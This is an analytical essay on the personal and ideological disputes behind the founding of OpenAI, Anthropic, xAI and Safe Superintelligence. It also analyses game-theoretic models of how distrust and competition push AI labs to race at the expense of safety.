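| By 2020 | The Amodeis and their allies formed an inner circle | Belief and power |
| 2020 | Amodei demanded a safety veto over releases | Belief and power |
| 2020 | The group planned a company in the "BATNA" channel and negotiated its exit | Power and credit |
| Late 2020 | Amodei wrote a memo proposing 75% public good and 25% market | Belief |

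### The layoffs and the countries plan

The earliest disagreement in these accounts came before Amodei joined OpenAI. In early 2016 he was living in a group house in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky had founded a philanthropy linked to effective altruism, a movement that took the dangers of AI seriously early on. Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, often visited. According to Hagey and Jin, he argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers should tell all 300 million Americans. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to broadcast the most dramatic forecasts, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first.

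Brockman later saw this conversation as an early sign of the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. He was judging in hindsight, since Amodei joined OpenAI a few months later and the two often worked together late into the night.

Relations had worsened by 2017. Universe, a project that trained AI agents to play games and use computers, was going badly. Musk, then OpenAI's main financial supporter, asked Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, for a spreadsheet of every employee's important contributions. OpenAI then dismissed between 10% and 20% of its 60 staff, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei thought the dismissals were needlessly cruel. The dismissals had little to do with AGI, so some of his distrust of Brockman and Sutskever probably began with how the two men treated people rather than with what they believed.

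The dispute that best fits the sociological explanation began that autumn, and accounts of it conflict. In Hagey and Jin's version, Amodei hired an ethics and policy adviser, who suggested to the leadership that OpenAI could coordinate AI companies and eventually help bring about an international agreement. Brockman saw in this a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, reasoning that including all of them would avoid destabilising the world order.

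Roose's account of the "countries plan" relies on five people who knew about it. As Long reports it, Brockman and Sutskever devised the plan to auction rights to OpenAI's future AGI among the United States and other major powers. They reasoned that governments would eventually take such an important technology from private companies anyway, so OpenAI might as well sell it early and use the money. QbitAI adds that the plan started as an international alliance to develop AGI jointly, share the benefits and manage the risks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) also says the plan involved the United States, China and Russia. StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* summarises the New Yorker reporters' account, in which Brockman allegedly proposed playing these three countries against one another.

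These versions differ on who had the idea and on how the sale would work. Selling to all the nuclear powers at once might preserve a balance between them, whereas an auction would make them compete. The versions may describe successive stages of one discussion, but Amodei's fear of an arms race is much easier to justify if OpenAI was considering an auction.

According to Long, he emailed Brockman, Sutskever and other executives in December 2017 to object that the plan would intensify an arms race, might lead to human-rights atrocities and would undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy. Hagey and Jin write that he regarded selling AGI to rivals such as Russia and China as close to treason and that he considered quitting.

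OpenAI says it briefly considered becoming an international collaboration but never considered selling AGI to any country. StationLM also records a denial by Brockman. The email does not disprove either denial, since it shows only what Amodei thought his colleagues were planning. They might have seen talk of preferential access as cooperation, even if he saw it as a sale. OpenAI never carried out the plan, and Microsoft later supplied money instead.

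The email is still the best evidence that belief contributed to the split. Amodei wrote it privately three years before he left, when he had no company to promote. His objections concerned who might get AGI and what OpenAI had said it was for, not his own position.

### Promises and credit

Musk left in early 2018, and Altman took over as leader. Hagey and Jin report that Altman and Amodei agreed that staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever because of the layoffs. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that neither Brockman nor Sutskever would be in charge, and Altman agreed. Brockman later mentioned in a meeting that Altman had told him and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job.

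Strictly speaking, the promises were compatible, because being able to remove a boss does not necessarily mean running the organisation. But the threat of dismissal would have given the two men a lot of influence over Altman, which Amodei thought he had prevented. Each side could have believed it was right. Hagey and Jin include no response from Altman or Brockman on this, or on the quarrels over the language project and credit.

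The language project was the start of the GPT series, which grew out of Alec Radford's work. Brockman wanted to join, and Altman lobbied on his behalf, but Dario Amodei, then research director, was determined to keep him out. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than accept Brockman. At a staff meeting, Dario listed reasons for excluding Brockman, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified, feeling that senior executives were using his preferences to fight each other. Brockman did not join the project.

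This dispute was mainly about power, although it also touched on belief. Amodei had argued in a 26-page internal paper in 2017, "Big Blob of Compute", that machine intelligence depends essentially on scale. If he was right, whoever ran the work on large language models might also be directing the route to AGI. But according to Hagey and Jin, the reason given at the staff meeting was about who could work with whom.

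His complaints about credit had even less to do with principle. He felt that Altman underplayed his role, and he was annoyed when Brockman discussed OpenAI's charter on a podcast, since he had contributed more to it than Brockman had. When he learned in 2018 that Brockman and Altman were going to meet Barack Obama, he was angry that nobody had told him.

In 2019 Amodei asked for promotion to vice-president of research, and Altman agreed. In an email to the board that November, Altman wrote that Amodei would report to him directly and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". This email is as useful for the rival explanation as the December 2017 email is for the sociological one, because it records a settlement about rank, publicity and conduct towards colleagues, made while both sides still hoped to work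 together.

Amodei remained dissatisfied with OpenAI after the promotion. QbitAI reports that in the same year he wrote to colleagues that the company's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure could eventually override it. He considered moving to DeepMind. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who worked on scaling at OpenAI, suggested instead that they start a company with everyone who cared about safety. If Amodei's main complaint had been a lack of recognition, the promotion should have made leaving less attractive, although he may have felt it came too late.

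Amodei also kept a record of occasions when he thought Altman had misled him. One concerned Microsoft's $1 billion investment and whether it could stop OpenAI from honouring its merge-and-assist clause. Altman says he does not remember that dispute. Another concerned GPT-3, which OpenAI gave to selected customers before wider release. Amodei was worried about misuse and asked who had access. According to Long, Altman gave him one list of approved customers, and Amodei later said he had discovered a longer one that Altman had not mentioned. Amodei suspected that managers had bypassed the safety review for commercial reasons.

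A record like this is likely to be one-sided, because a suspicious person writes down broken promises more readily than kept ones. But Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Sutskever also compiled such evidence, and that Farrow and Marantz described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever was one of the people Amodei had wanted kept out of charge in 2018, so his agreement is harder to attribute to factional loyalty, though both men later founded competitors to OpenAI.

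In 2020 the executives began to accuse one another openly. Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room and said they had been encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. He said another executive had told him, so Daniela fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having named her as his source, and the Amodeis began shouting at him. In March Altman asked his executives to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela of creating bureaucratic procedures to get her way, and she rebutted him point by point.

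### An organisation inside the organisation

The Amodeis' allies had meanwhile become a recognisable faction. Hagey and Jin write that colleagues called them "the pandas", after Dario's fondness for the animal. By 2020, in Roose's account, they had private Slack channels and used safety terms that outsiders found hard to follow.

People disagreed about what the group was for. Supporters thought its members were the ones who took the dangers of AI most seriously. A former colleague recalled that Amodei would declare OpenAI had to do something because it was morally right, and that invoking safety became an easy way to win any argument. This annoyed people on other teams, because disagreeing with him made them look as if they didn't care about safety. Managers suspected him of using safety to gain control, while he thought they would drop any precaution that got in the way of revenue.

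The way Amodei argued matters more to the sociological explanation than the private channels do, because every large company has cliques. Colleagues who disagree about a release date can choose one halfway between their proposals. But if one of them considers the later date a moral duty, that person will see even a compromise as a moral failure. Amodei also had a practical reason to argue in moral terms, since it often worked.

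### The veto and the exit

By 2020 Amodei had assembled six prospective co-founders. Before leaving, he gave Altman a list of conditions for staying. In Roose's account, the most important was that the safety team, which Amodei led, be able to veto new product releases. He expected Altman to refuse but hoped the demand would lead to a compromise.

Hagey and Jin describe different terms. When Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. He may well have made all these demands at different points. But the final quarrel would seem to be about safety to a reader who knew only about the veto, and about management structure to one who knew only about Brockman and the board.

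Amodei's demands fit together, because a veto is worth little to someone whose boss can overrule or dismiss him, and reporting to the board would have given him some protection. Together they would have let one executive stop OpenAI from selling its work, with limited control by the chief executive. Altman could have refused that without being indifferent to safety. Amodei no longer believed Altman's assurances, so a promise to consult the safety team would have been nearly worthless to him. There is no sign that anyone offered a veto held by someone outside Amodei's group, so it is unclear whether he would have accepted one.

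During the negotiations the seven shared a secret Slack channel called "BATNA", short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a business-school term for what a negotiator will do if the talks fail. They discussed which researchers to recruit, where to find money, how many processors they would need and what to call the new company. This preparation was sensible and strengthened their position, but it makes it harder to judge whether their final demands were sincere, because people who have half planned a company may not mind much if their employer refuses them.

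Once it was clear that Altman would not meet the conditions, the group hired lawyers to negotiate what participants called "the Divorce". Daniela Amodei led the talks. The group got a few weeks to invite OpenAI employees to join them, and promised not to recruit any more for a year after that. They could take some internal research documents, and each side agreed not to disparage the other.

The founders had a better start than most researchers who leave a lab, because OpenAI let the new company take part of its staff and some of its research. The company still had no computers or data, so it depended on investors for them. The agreement not to disparage each other also limits what anyone can learn from Anthropic's early statements. If the founders said little in public about distrusting Altman in 2021, they may only have been keeping that agreement.

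Amodei announced the departures at an online staff meeting in December 2020. Jack Clark, the head of policy and one of the seven founders of Anthropic, typed "I love you all" into the chat. OpenAI then removed the departing employees from the meeting, cancelled their accounts and locked their laptops. Hagey and Jin count nearly a dozen employees who left in addition to the Amodeis. Roose counts seven, who were the founders, and the recruitment period probably explains much of the difference.

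In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that distinguished two types of AI company. A market company, such as OpenAI, expects to improve the world by building and selling products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He wrote that the ideal would be 75% public good and 25% market.

The memo is about belief, but it is weaker evidence of his motives than the 2017 email, because by then he was leaving and needed a purpose for the new company. The memo also shows that he did not object to selling products as such. He initially planned a research lab of about 50 people, and the founders estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion. A lab of that size was unlikely to raise that much without promising investors a large commercial business, so the 25% was always likely to grow.

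### How well the models fit

The case fits the start of Sani and Todman's sequence well. Amodei saw the countries plan as a change to OpenAI's purpose and wrote that it would undermine the organisation's moral legitimacy. The plan never took effect, but in the model, a proposal is enough. His 2019 email suggests a more settled belief that commercial pressure would change OpenAI whatever its leaders promised. The private channels and the argument over Brockman's place on the language project are signs that OpenAI no longer felt like one group. They may also have been a cause, since colleagues who found the safety group's jargon impenetrable had their own reasons to feel excluded.

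There is less evidence that Amodei and Clark left OpenAI because they felt unheard, since both were able to change its decisions. Amodei was one of the most influential people at the company, which dropped the plan he opposed, excluded Brockman from the language project and promoted Amodei. Clark stopped Altman's proposal to give the rapper Kanye West early access to GPT-3.

They lacked a reliable way to make decisions last. Amodei could win an argument and still not know whether Altman had told someone else the opposite. Leaders of the American churches that split over slavery had similar trouble making settlements last. At OpenAI, a safety veto would have turned Amodei's influence into a formal right. The survey of church officials measured whether people thought they could express dissent. A better measure for this case would be whether they thought agreements with their leaders would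 hold.

Hirschman's model describes the negotiations well. Amodei used the possibility of leaving to extract a promise in 2018 and tried to use it again in 2020. He considered leaving in 2017 and 2019 but stayed both times, as a loyal member would. Another possible reason he stayed is that OpenAI gave him the staff and computers to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, which few other employers could have matched. The group left in the year GPT-3 appeared, when its members were probably more attractive to investors than ever.

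Hirschman's point about harms that people cannot escape by leaving helps explain why Amodei chose to start a company. If he expected OpenAI to build AGI and mishandle it, a quiet job elsewhere would not have protected him. DeepMind would have let him keep working on the problem, but it already had leaders. Kaplan's suggestion offered the founders a way to influence AGI without trusting anyone else's management, as well as a company of their own.

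The timing of Amodei's departure favours the rival explanation. The sociological account predicts a split after a decision that looks like a betrayal, but Amodei stayed for three years after the countries plan and left soon after losing a fight for control. There is more support for the account's prediction about how founders justify themselves. Amodei distrusted OpenAI's leaders specifically, and he had said so privately long before he needed to recruit anyone.

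### Can distrust be separated from belief?

In June 2026 Amodei explained why he left OpenAI in an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, asking what the point of arguing was "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he left OpenAI* presents this as an admission that he left because he did not trust the people in charge, but he mentioned vision first and did not rank distrust above safety. He was also recalling events from more than five years earlier, as the head of a competing company.

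It may not be possible to rank them. In most companies, an employee can agree with the strategy and still think the boss dishonest, but Amodei's belief was partly about who could be trusted with AGI, so Altman's honesty was relevant to it. A hidden customer list would be an irritation at an ordinary software firm, but to someone who expects the software to become enormously powerful, it is evidence about whether the person who hid the list should control that software.

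This reasoning can turn any grudge into a matter of principle, because anyone who dislikes a colleague at an AGI lab can conclude, perhaps sincerely, that the colleague is unfit to control AGI. People at OpenAI accuse the Amodeis of roughly this, describing them as hungry for power and skilled at presenting their ambition as concern for safety.

Anthropic's later history shows that Amodei cared about who led an AGI project at least as much as about its policies. He left OpenAI worried about commercial pressure, and within five years he was running a company with thousands of employees and preparing to take it public. He had also considered joining DeepMind, which belonged to Google. Evidently he could accept a commercial AGI project under some leaders. This is consistent with both a sincere belief that safety depends on who is in charge and a desire to be in charge himself.

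Amodei's resentment over the Obama meeting cannot explain why six colleagues left with him to found Anthropic, which makes a purely personal explanation less likely. Some had grievances of their own, and all stood to gain from founding a company, but they had also spent months in a group organised around safety.

The two motives are easier to separate in single incidents than in the whole quarrel. Distrust probably came from belief when the alleged misconduct concerned access to AGI and the person objecting had no rank or credit at stake. The email about the countries plan meets both conditions fairly well. The complaints about publicity meet neither, and the veto meets only the first, because Amodei would have held it himself. Clark's objection to Kanye West meets both, since he gained nothing obvious by making it, but OpenAI settled that dispute in his favour and he left anyway.

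## Founding a lab to keep AGI out of someone else's hands

Amodei's group was one of several that started a lab because they distrusted the people running another. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google in 2015. Musk distrusted both Google and OpenAI when he launched xAI in 2023, and Sutskever set up Safe Superintelligence in 2024, seven months after his attempt to remove Altman failed. Their reasoning has three steps:

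1. Somebody will build AGI, whatever any one group decides to do.
2. The organisation in the lead is not trustworthy enough to have it.
3. People with better motives must therefore compete with it.

The first two steps aren't enough to support the third. The newcomers must also catch up, keep their motives once they need money and customers, and do more good than the extra competition does harm. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the last point, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that racers may overestimate the gains from winning.

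### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman put the argument to Musk. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. He was also courting Musk as a financial backer, so he may have written what he thought Musk wanted to hear.

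Musk's own fear is better documented, because he expressed it when he had nobody to persuade. When Brockman asked him in February 2016 what to pay researchers, Musk answered that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In another email, which Tech Emails published from the trial exhibits, colleagues told Musk they shared his concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". By 2017 Altman had a similar worry about Musk. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Musk's wish for complete control of a planned OpenAI subsidiary made Altman "extremely uncomfortable".

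Musk distrusted Google because of its dominance in AI and because of its co-founder, Larry Page. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his testimony that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI. In Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk recounts asking Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Musk, Page replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived, then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk has told this story for years, most recently as a plaintiff, and it makes him look good, but if it is accurate, he had a serious reason to want another lab.

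The founders' case was strong in 2015 because so few organisations were trying to build AGI. A second lab affects who controls a technology much more than a sixth does. The founders also tried to design the lab so that its motives would last. Under Altman's June 2015 plan, a foundation would own the technology, five people would decide how to use it, and researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Brockman argued that spreading AI widely would be safe because many agents with similar capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check.

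Within a month of the launch, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court documents challenged this last idea, warning Musk that open-sourcing AI "may increase the risk to the world". Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever, who replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while, he wrote, partly "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". The founders did not hide this, and Brockman drafted a similar answer for Wired that March. But the plan gave the public a weaker safeguard than OpenAI's talk of openness suggested, because the lab would share less as its technology became more powerful.

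Recruits seem to have taken the purpose seriously. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, and that the new staff were joking that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. He also raised their pay, and members of the founding team ended up with salaries of $275,000 plus stock in Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he ran. Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year, and someone who turns down that much money probably believes at least part of what they have heard about the mission.

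### xAI and the choice to take part

Eight years later, Musk used the same argument against the lab he had helped create. In 2023 he and more than 1,000 other people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development (Fortune, 2023). He launched xAI that July. Asked about it that day, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but "it doesn't seem like that is realistic", so he would try to "grow an AI in a good way" (NBC San Diego).

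Wanting a pause is consistent with building AI when nobody else will stop. In *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries*, Hawley reported Musk's fuller explanation that he could be either a spectator or a participant, and that a spectator cannot do much to influence the outcome. Musk said he wanted to improve on Google DeepMind and "OpenAI Microsoft". Both depended on publicly traded companies, whereas xAI was private and, he argued, freer from market pressure. He also thought competition kept companies honest and did not want a "unipolar world" in which one firm dominated.

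Musk also made a technical argument that programmers who give an AI a fixed morality risk producing its opposite, so the safest AI would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He expected such an AI to preserve humanity because it would find people more interesting than empty planets. This is the weakest part of his case, because scientists also find laboratory animals interesting, and a curious AI might have reasons to experiment on people.

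The argument about monopoly had also weakened since 2015. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already competing when xAI started, so there was no longer a risk of having only one serious lab. The corporate structure that Musk presented as an advantage did not last. By April 2026 SpaceX owned xAI and was preparing to go public. Musk said in court that running an AI company for profit creates "some safety risk" and, when OpenAI's lawyer asked, agreed that this applied to xAI. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) adds that he objects to turning a non-profit into a business, not to for-profit AI companies in general. But he had told the same jury that safety required AGI's builders to be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns" (quoted in Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026).

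OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Musk's fears grew stronger whenever someone else was in charge. As with Amodei, that would fit both a sincere belief about who can be trusted with AGI and a wish to control it.

### The superalignment team and Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever first tried to make AGI safe inside OpenAI. In 2023 the company created a "superalignment" team, led by him and Jan Leike, to work on aligning AI much more capable than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date". That share of OpenAI's processing power was potentially worth more than $1 billion. Leike later described the team as "a pretty effective retention tool".

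Farrow and Marantz investigated the promise for their New Yorker article, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who worked on or closely with the team said it had received 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of it came from the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was reserving better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

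The two percentages may not measure the same thing. OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had already secured in 2023, while the four people described a share of the company's total compute, which was growing. But growth alone would turn 20% into 2% only if the total had risen tenfold before OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024. When Leike complained to Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic, which suggests that the promise and the allocation did differ.

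Sutskever had meanwhile lost the fight over OpenAI's leadership. He had 70 pages of Slack messages as evidence against Altman and Brockman and helped remove Altman in November 2023, but Altman returned five days later. Sutskever left the following May and announced Safe Superintelligence in June with Daniel Levy, an OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024).

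The three founders described a lab with "one goal and one product". According to OODA Loop, they promised to develop safety and capabilities "in tandem" and to keep both "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", so they could "scale in peace".

Of the founding arguments, Sutskever's offers the most specific remedy, which is for the lab to sell nothing until it has finished. Even honest managers will be tempted to give a safety team's chips to a product that customers are paying for, and a lab with nothing to sell does not face that choice. The superalignment team's experience is a good example of the problem, though the founders did not mention it in their announcement. But a lab without revenue must keep persuading investors, who presumably expect a return eventually, so the founders have postponed commercial pressure, and perhaps weakened it, without escaping it. Safe Superintelligence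 had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

### The unilateralist's curse

Founders can be sincere and careful and still produce too many labs. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain how in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider an initiative that any one of several groups could undertake without the others' agreement. Every group wants what is best for everyone, but each makes its own estimate of whether the initiative would help, and estimates contain errors. The initiative goes ahead if the most optimistic group thinks it would help, even if all the others disagree.

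Suppose founding a particular lab would do harm, and each of N groups has a probability p of wrongly judging it good. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one group goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten groups and a 10% chance of error each, there is about a 65% chance that somebody founds the lab. With 20 groups, the chance is about 88%.

AGI founders do not judge independently. They know one another, have often worked together and read the same arguments. Musk invested in DeepMind, co-founded OpenAI and founded xAI, so one man's judgement contributed to three labs. If all ten groups always reached the same conclusion, the chance of at least one mistaken founding would fall from 65% back to 10%, but a mistake would then produce ten labs at once. The average number of mistaken foundings is one in both cases, and in a race ten simultaneous mistakes could be much worse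 than a single one. Founding a lab can also give later founders another lab to distrust, as the founding of OpenAI did for Amodei, Musk and Sutskever.

Other assumptions in the model make founders' judgment look more reliable than it is. Bostrom and colleagues assume that nobody acts from self-interest and that errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic, but founders gain money and status from going ahead. They also assume that the initiative is equally valuable whoever undertakes it, whereas founders justify their labs by arguing that it matters who builds AGI. To accept that argument, founders must judge their own trustworthiness, and most people judge themselves generously.

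One of the paper's historical examples closely resembles the founding of an AGI lab. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. According to the paper, it may be too soon to judge his decision to confide in colleagues, but his fear of a rival helped start a programme that continued after he no longer believed it was justified.

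Bostrom and colleagues recommend that a group in this position ask what it would mean if everyone else had decided against acting. In one version of their model, which puts the initiative's value and the size of the errors on the same scale, a group deciding alone should act whenever it estimates the value to be above zero, but one of four groups should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. The groups could also vote, or agree to wait, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they suspended some genetic research until a conference could discuss its safety. OpenAI's founders considered at least one outside objection, the warning about openness, but only after the launch.

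None of this proves that founding a lab is wrong. If a new lab would do good, having many potential founders makes it more likely that one of them will see this. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks have often caused what people now regard as progress, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. The Pentagon Papers might have stayed secret if Daniel Ellsberg had waited for a majority of those with access to approve the leak. A founder in 2015 could also argue that holding back would not prevent AGI, because Google would be free to continue. The curse gives a founder reason to demand stronger evidence, but it cannot show whether the evidence for a particular lab is strong enough.

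### How distrust enters a race

The unilateralist's curse concerns the decision to enter the race, while *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens once several teams are competing. Each of n teams has a capability c, its skill at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

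A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team that is as careful as its rivals cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

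s = μ/(en),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Higher enmity and more teams both reduce safety. A higher μ increases it, because teams gain less by skimping when skill matters more.

With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 1/2, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams take full precautions. The formula gives these probabilities of disaster for μ = 1:

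| Teams | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 80% |

Armstrong and colleagues keep the number of teams fixed, but their figures also show why someone would enter the race. A team with no competitors gains nothing by cutting safety, so it takes full precautions and is certain to succeed. An outsider with an enmity of 1 values that success at 0. If the outsider enters, both teams cut their safety to 1/2. The outsider then has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance of succeeding, so its expected value rises from 0 to 0.25. Entering is rational for the outsider, but it raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 50% and leaves anyone who would have been content with either winner much worse off.

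Ideological distrust can act directly as enmity. Musk says Page would have accepted human extinction so long as AI survived. Someone who believes that about a rival will see little difference between the rival's success and a disaster, which puts e close to 1. Fear of an "AGI dictatorship" has the same effect, because the fear is of what a rival would do with working AI.

Fear that a rival is careless differs slightly from enmity because it concerns the rival's safety level, which the model assumes is the same for every team. But it also makes winning more valuable. A team with a safety level of 0.9 that estimates its rival's at 0.5 gains 0.4 by winning, even if it has no enmity. It may cut its own precautions slightly to stay ahead. If the rival thinks the same about it, both can become less safe while believing that they are protecting everyone else.

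Greed can also raise e, since a firm that wants the profits from AGI prefers its own success to a competitor's. The model therefore supports the claim that hostility makes a race more dangerous, but it cannot show whether the hostility between AGI labs comes from belief or commercial interest. In either case, the model implies that teams should build trust, share discoveries and merge where they can.

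### What newer models change

Later models show that labs can race dangerously without ideological distrust. In one, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms keep racing even when AGI has a negative expected value. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists behind the model, told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". A profit-seeking firm thus faces the same choice Musk did, between being a spectator and a participant.

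Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how racing might affect the risk of catastrophe in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much compute goes into research, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%. Gan presents the racing figures as a scenario, not a forecast. The labs race because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates and because each wants the commercial prize. The prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk in the main case and 44% in a milder one.

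Gan also finds that openness, which was OpenAI's original plan, would keep any lab from getting ahead if every lab published its capabilities findings immediately, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Openness in practice falls well short of this, because labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign competitors can read whatever they release. Sutskever's plan to share less as AI became more powerful would have removed the benefit of openness when it was most needed.

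Careful newcomers often hope to lead by example. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer some support for this, finding that competitors should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only partly, so one restrained lab achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them. Both results depend on rivals believing the commitment, and a lab that must show progress to raise billions of dollars may find it hard to convince them.

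Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful. In their model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they hold AI to the pace of safety knowledge out of self-interest. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last, so much may depend on what each firm expects of the other.

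A simpler game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three ranges. If two players must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, only unsafe play is stable when its maximum risk is below about 52%. Only safe play is stable above about 92%, and both are possible in between. The experiment's main finding was that falling behind pushed participants towards unsafe choices, which is bad news for founders because a new lab normally starts behind.

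Fudenberg and Koh also reverse an earlier finding by Armstrong and colleagues that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. In the earlier model, with two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the teams have this information. Those teams choose a safety level only once, and a team that sees a close rival has reason to take more risks. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up, so visibility discourages cheating. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before anyone reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

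Firms that lose only profit when a rival leads may show restraint to avoid a disaster. Ideological distrust could undo that restraint, because a founder who thinks a rival's success is nearly as bad as a disaster has less to gain from cooperating to prevent one. This may be one reason labs whose leaders describe the risk as high have kept racing.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) finds that firms sometimes delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments, and that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike. Labs that share former staff probably also share methods, so a field that grows when labs split could be especially prone to such a race.

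### What the new labs did

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI fit the sociological prediction that founders will justify a new lab by their distrust of a particular existing one. Safe Superintelligence fits less clearly, since its founding statement accused nobody by name. But Sutskever's evidence against Altman dates from before he left OpenAI, and he had concluded that Altman's conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". Of the five main labs founded after DeepMind, Thinking Machines is the only one whose founders showed no clear sign of this motive.

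Altman and Musk singled out Google and DeepMind in private, while Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field "as a neutral group". Sutskever's memos were also harsher than his launch statement. This suggests that distrust was not mainly a recruiting line, since founders would express it most strongly in public if it were. Musk's launch of xAI fits the recruiting explanation better, because he announced the company after publicly accusing OpenAI and Google of ignoring the risks, as The Tribune reported. Even at OpenAI, distrust was mixed with recruiting. Musk told Altman that the "whole point" of its launch announcement was to attract talent, and a moral advantage over DeepMind helped with that.

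The founders did less well at slowing the race or making it safer. OpenAI's ChatGPT brought billions of dollars into the industry and frightened Google into moving faster. Some of this would have happened eventually without OpenAI, but Google, which had developed much of the underlying technology, had been slower to turn it into a product. OpenAI did prevent the monopoly its founders feared. Whether that was worth a faster race depends on how Google would have behaved without a serious competitor, which nobody can observe.

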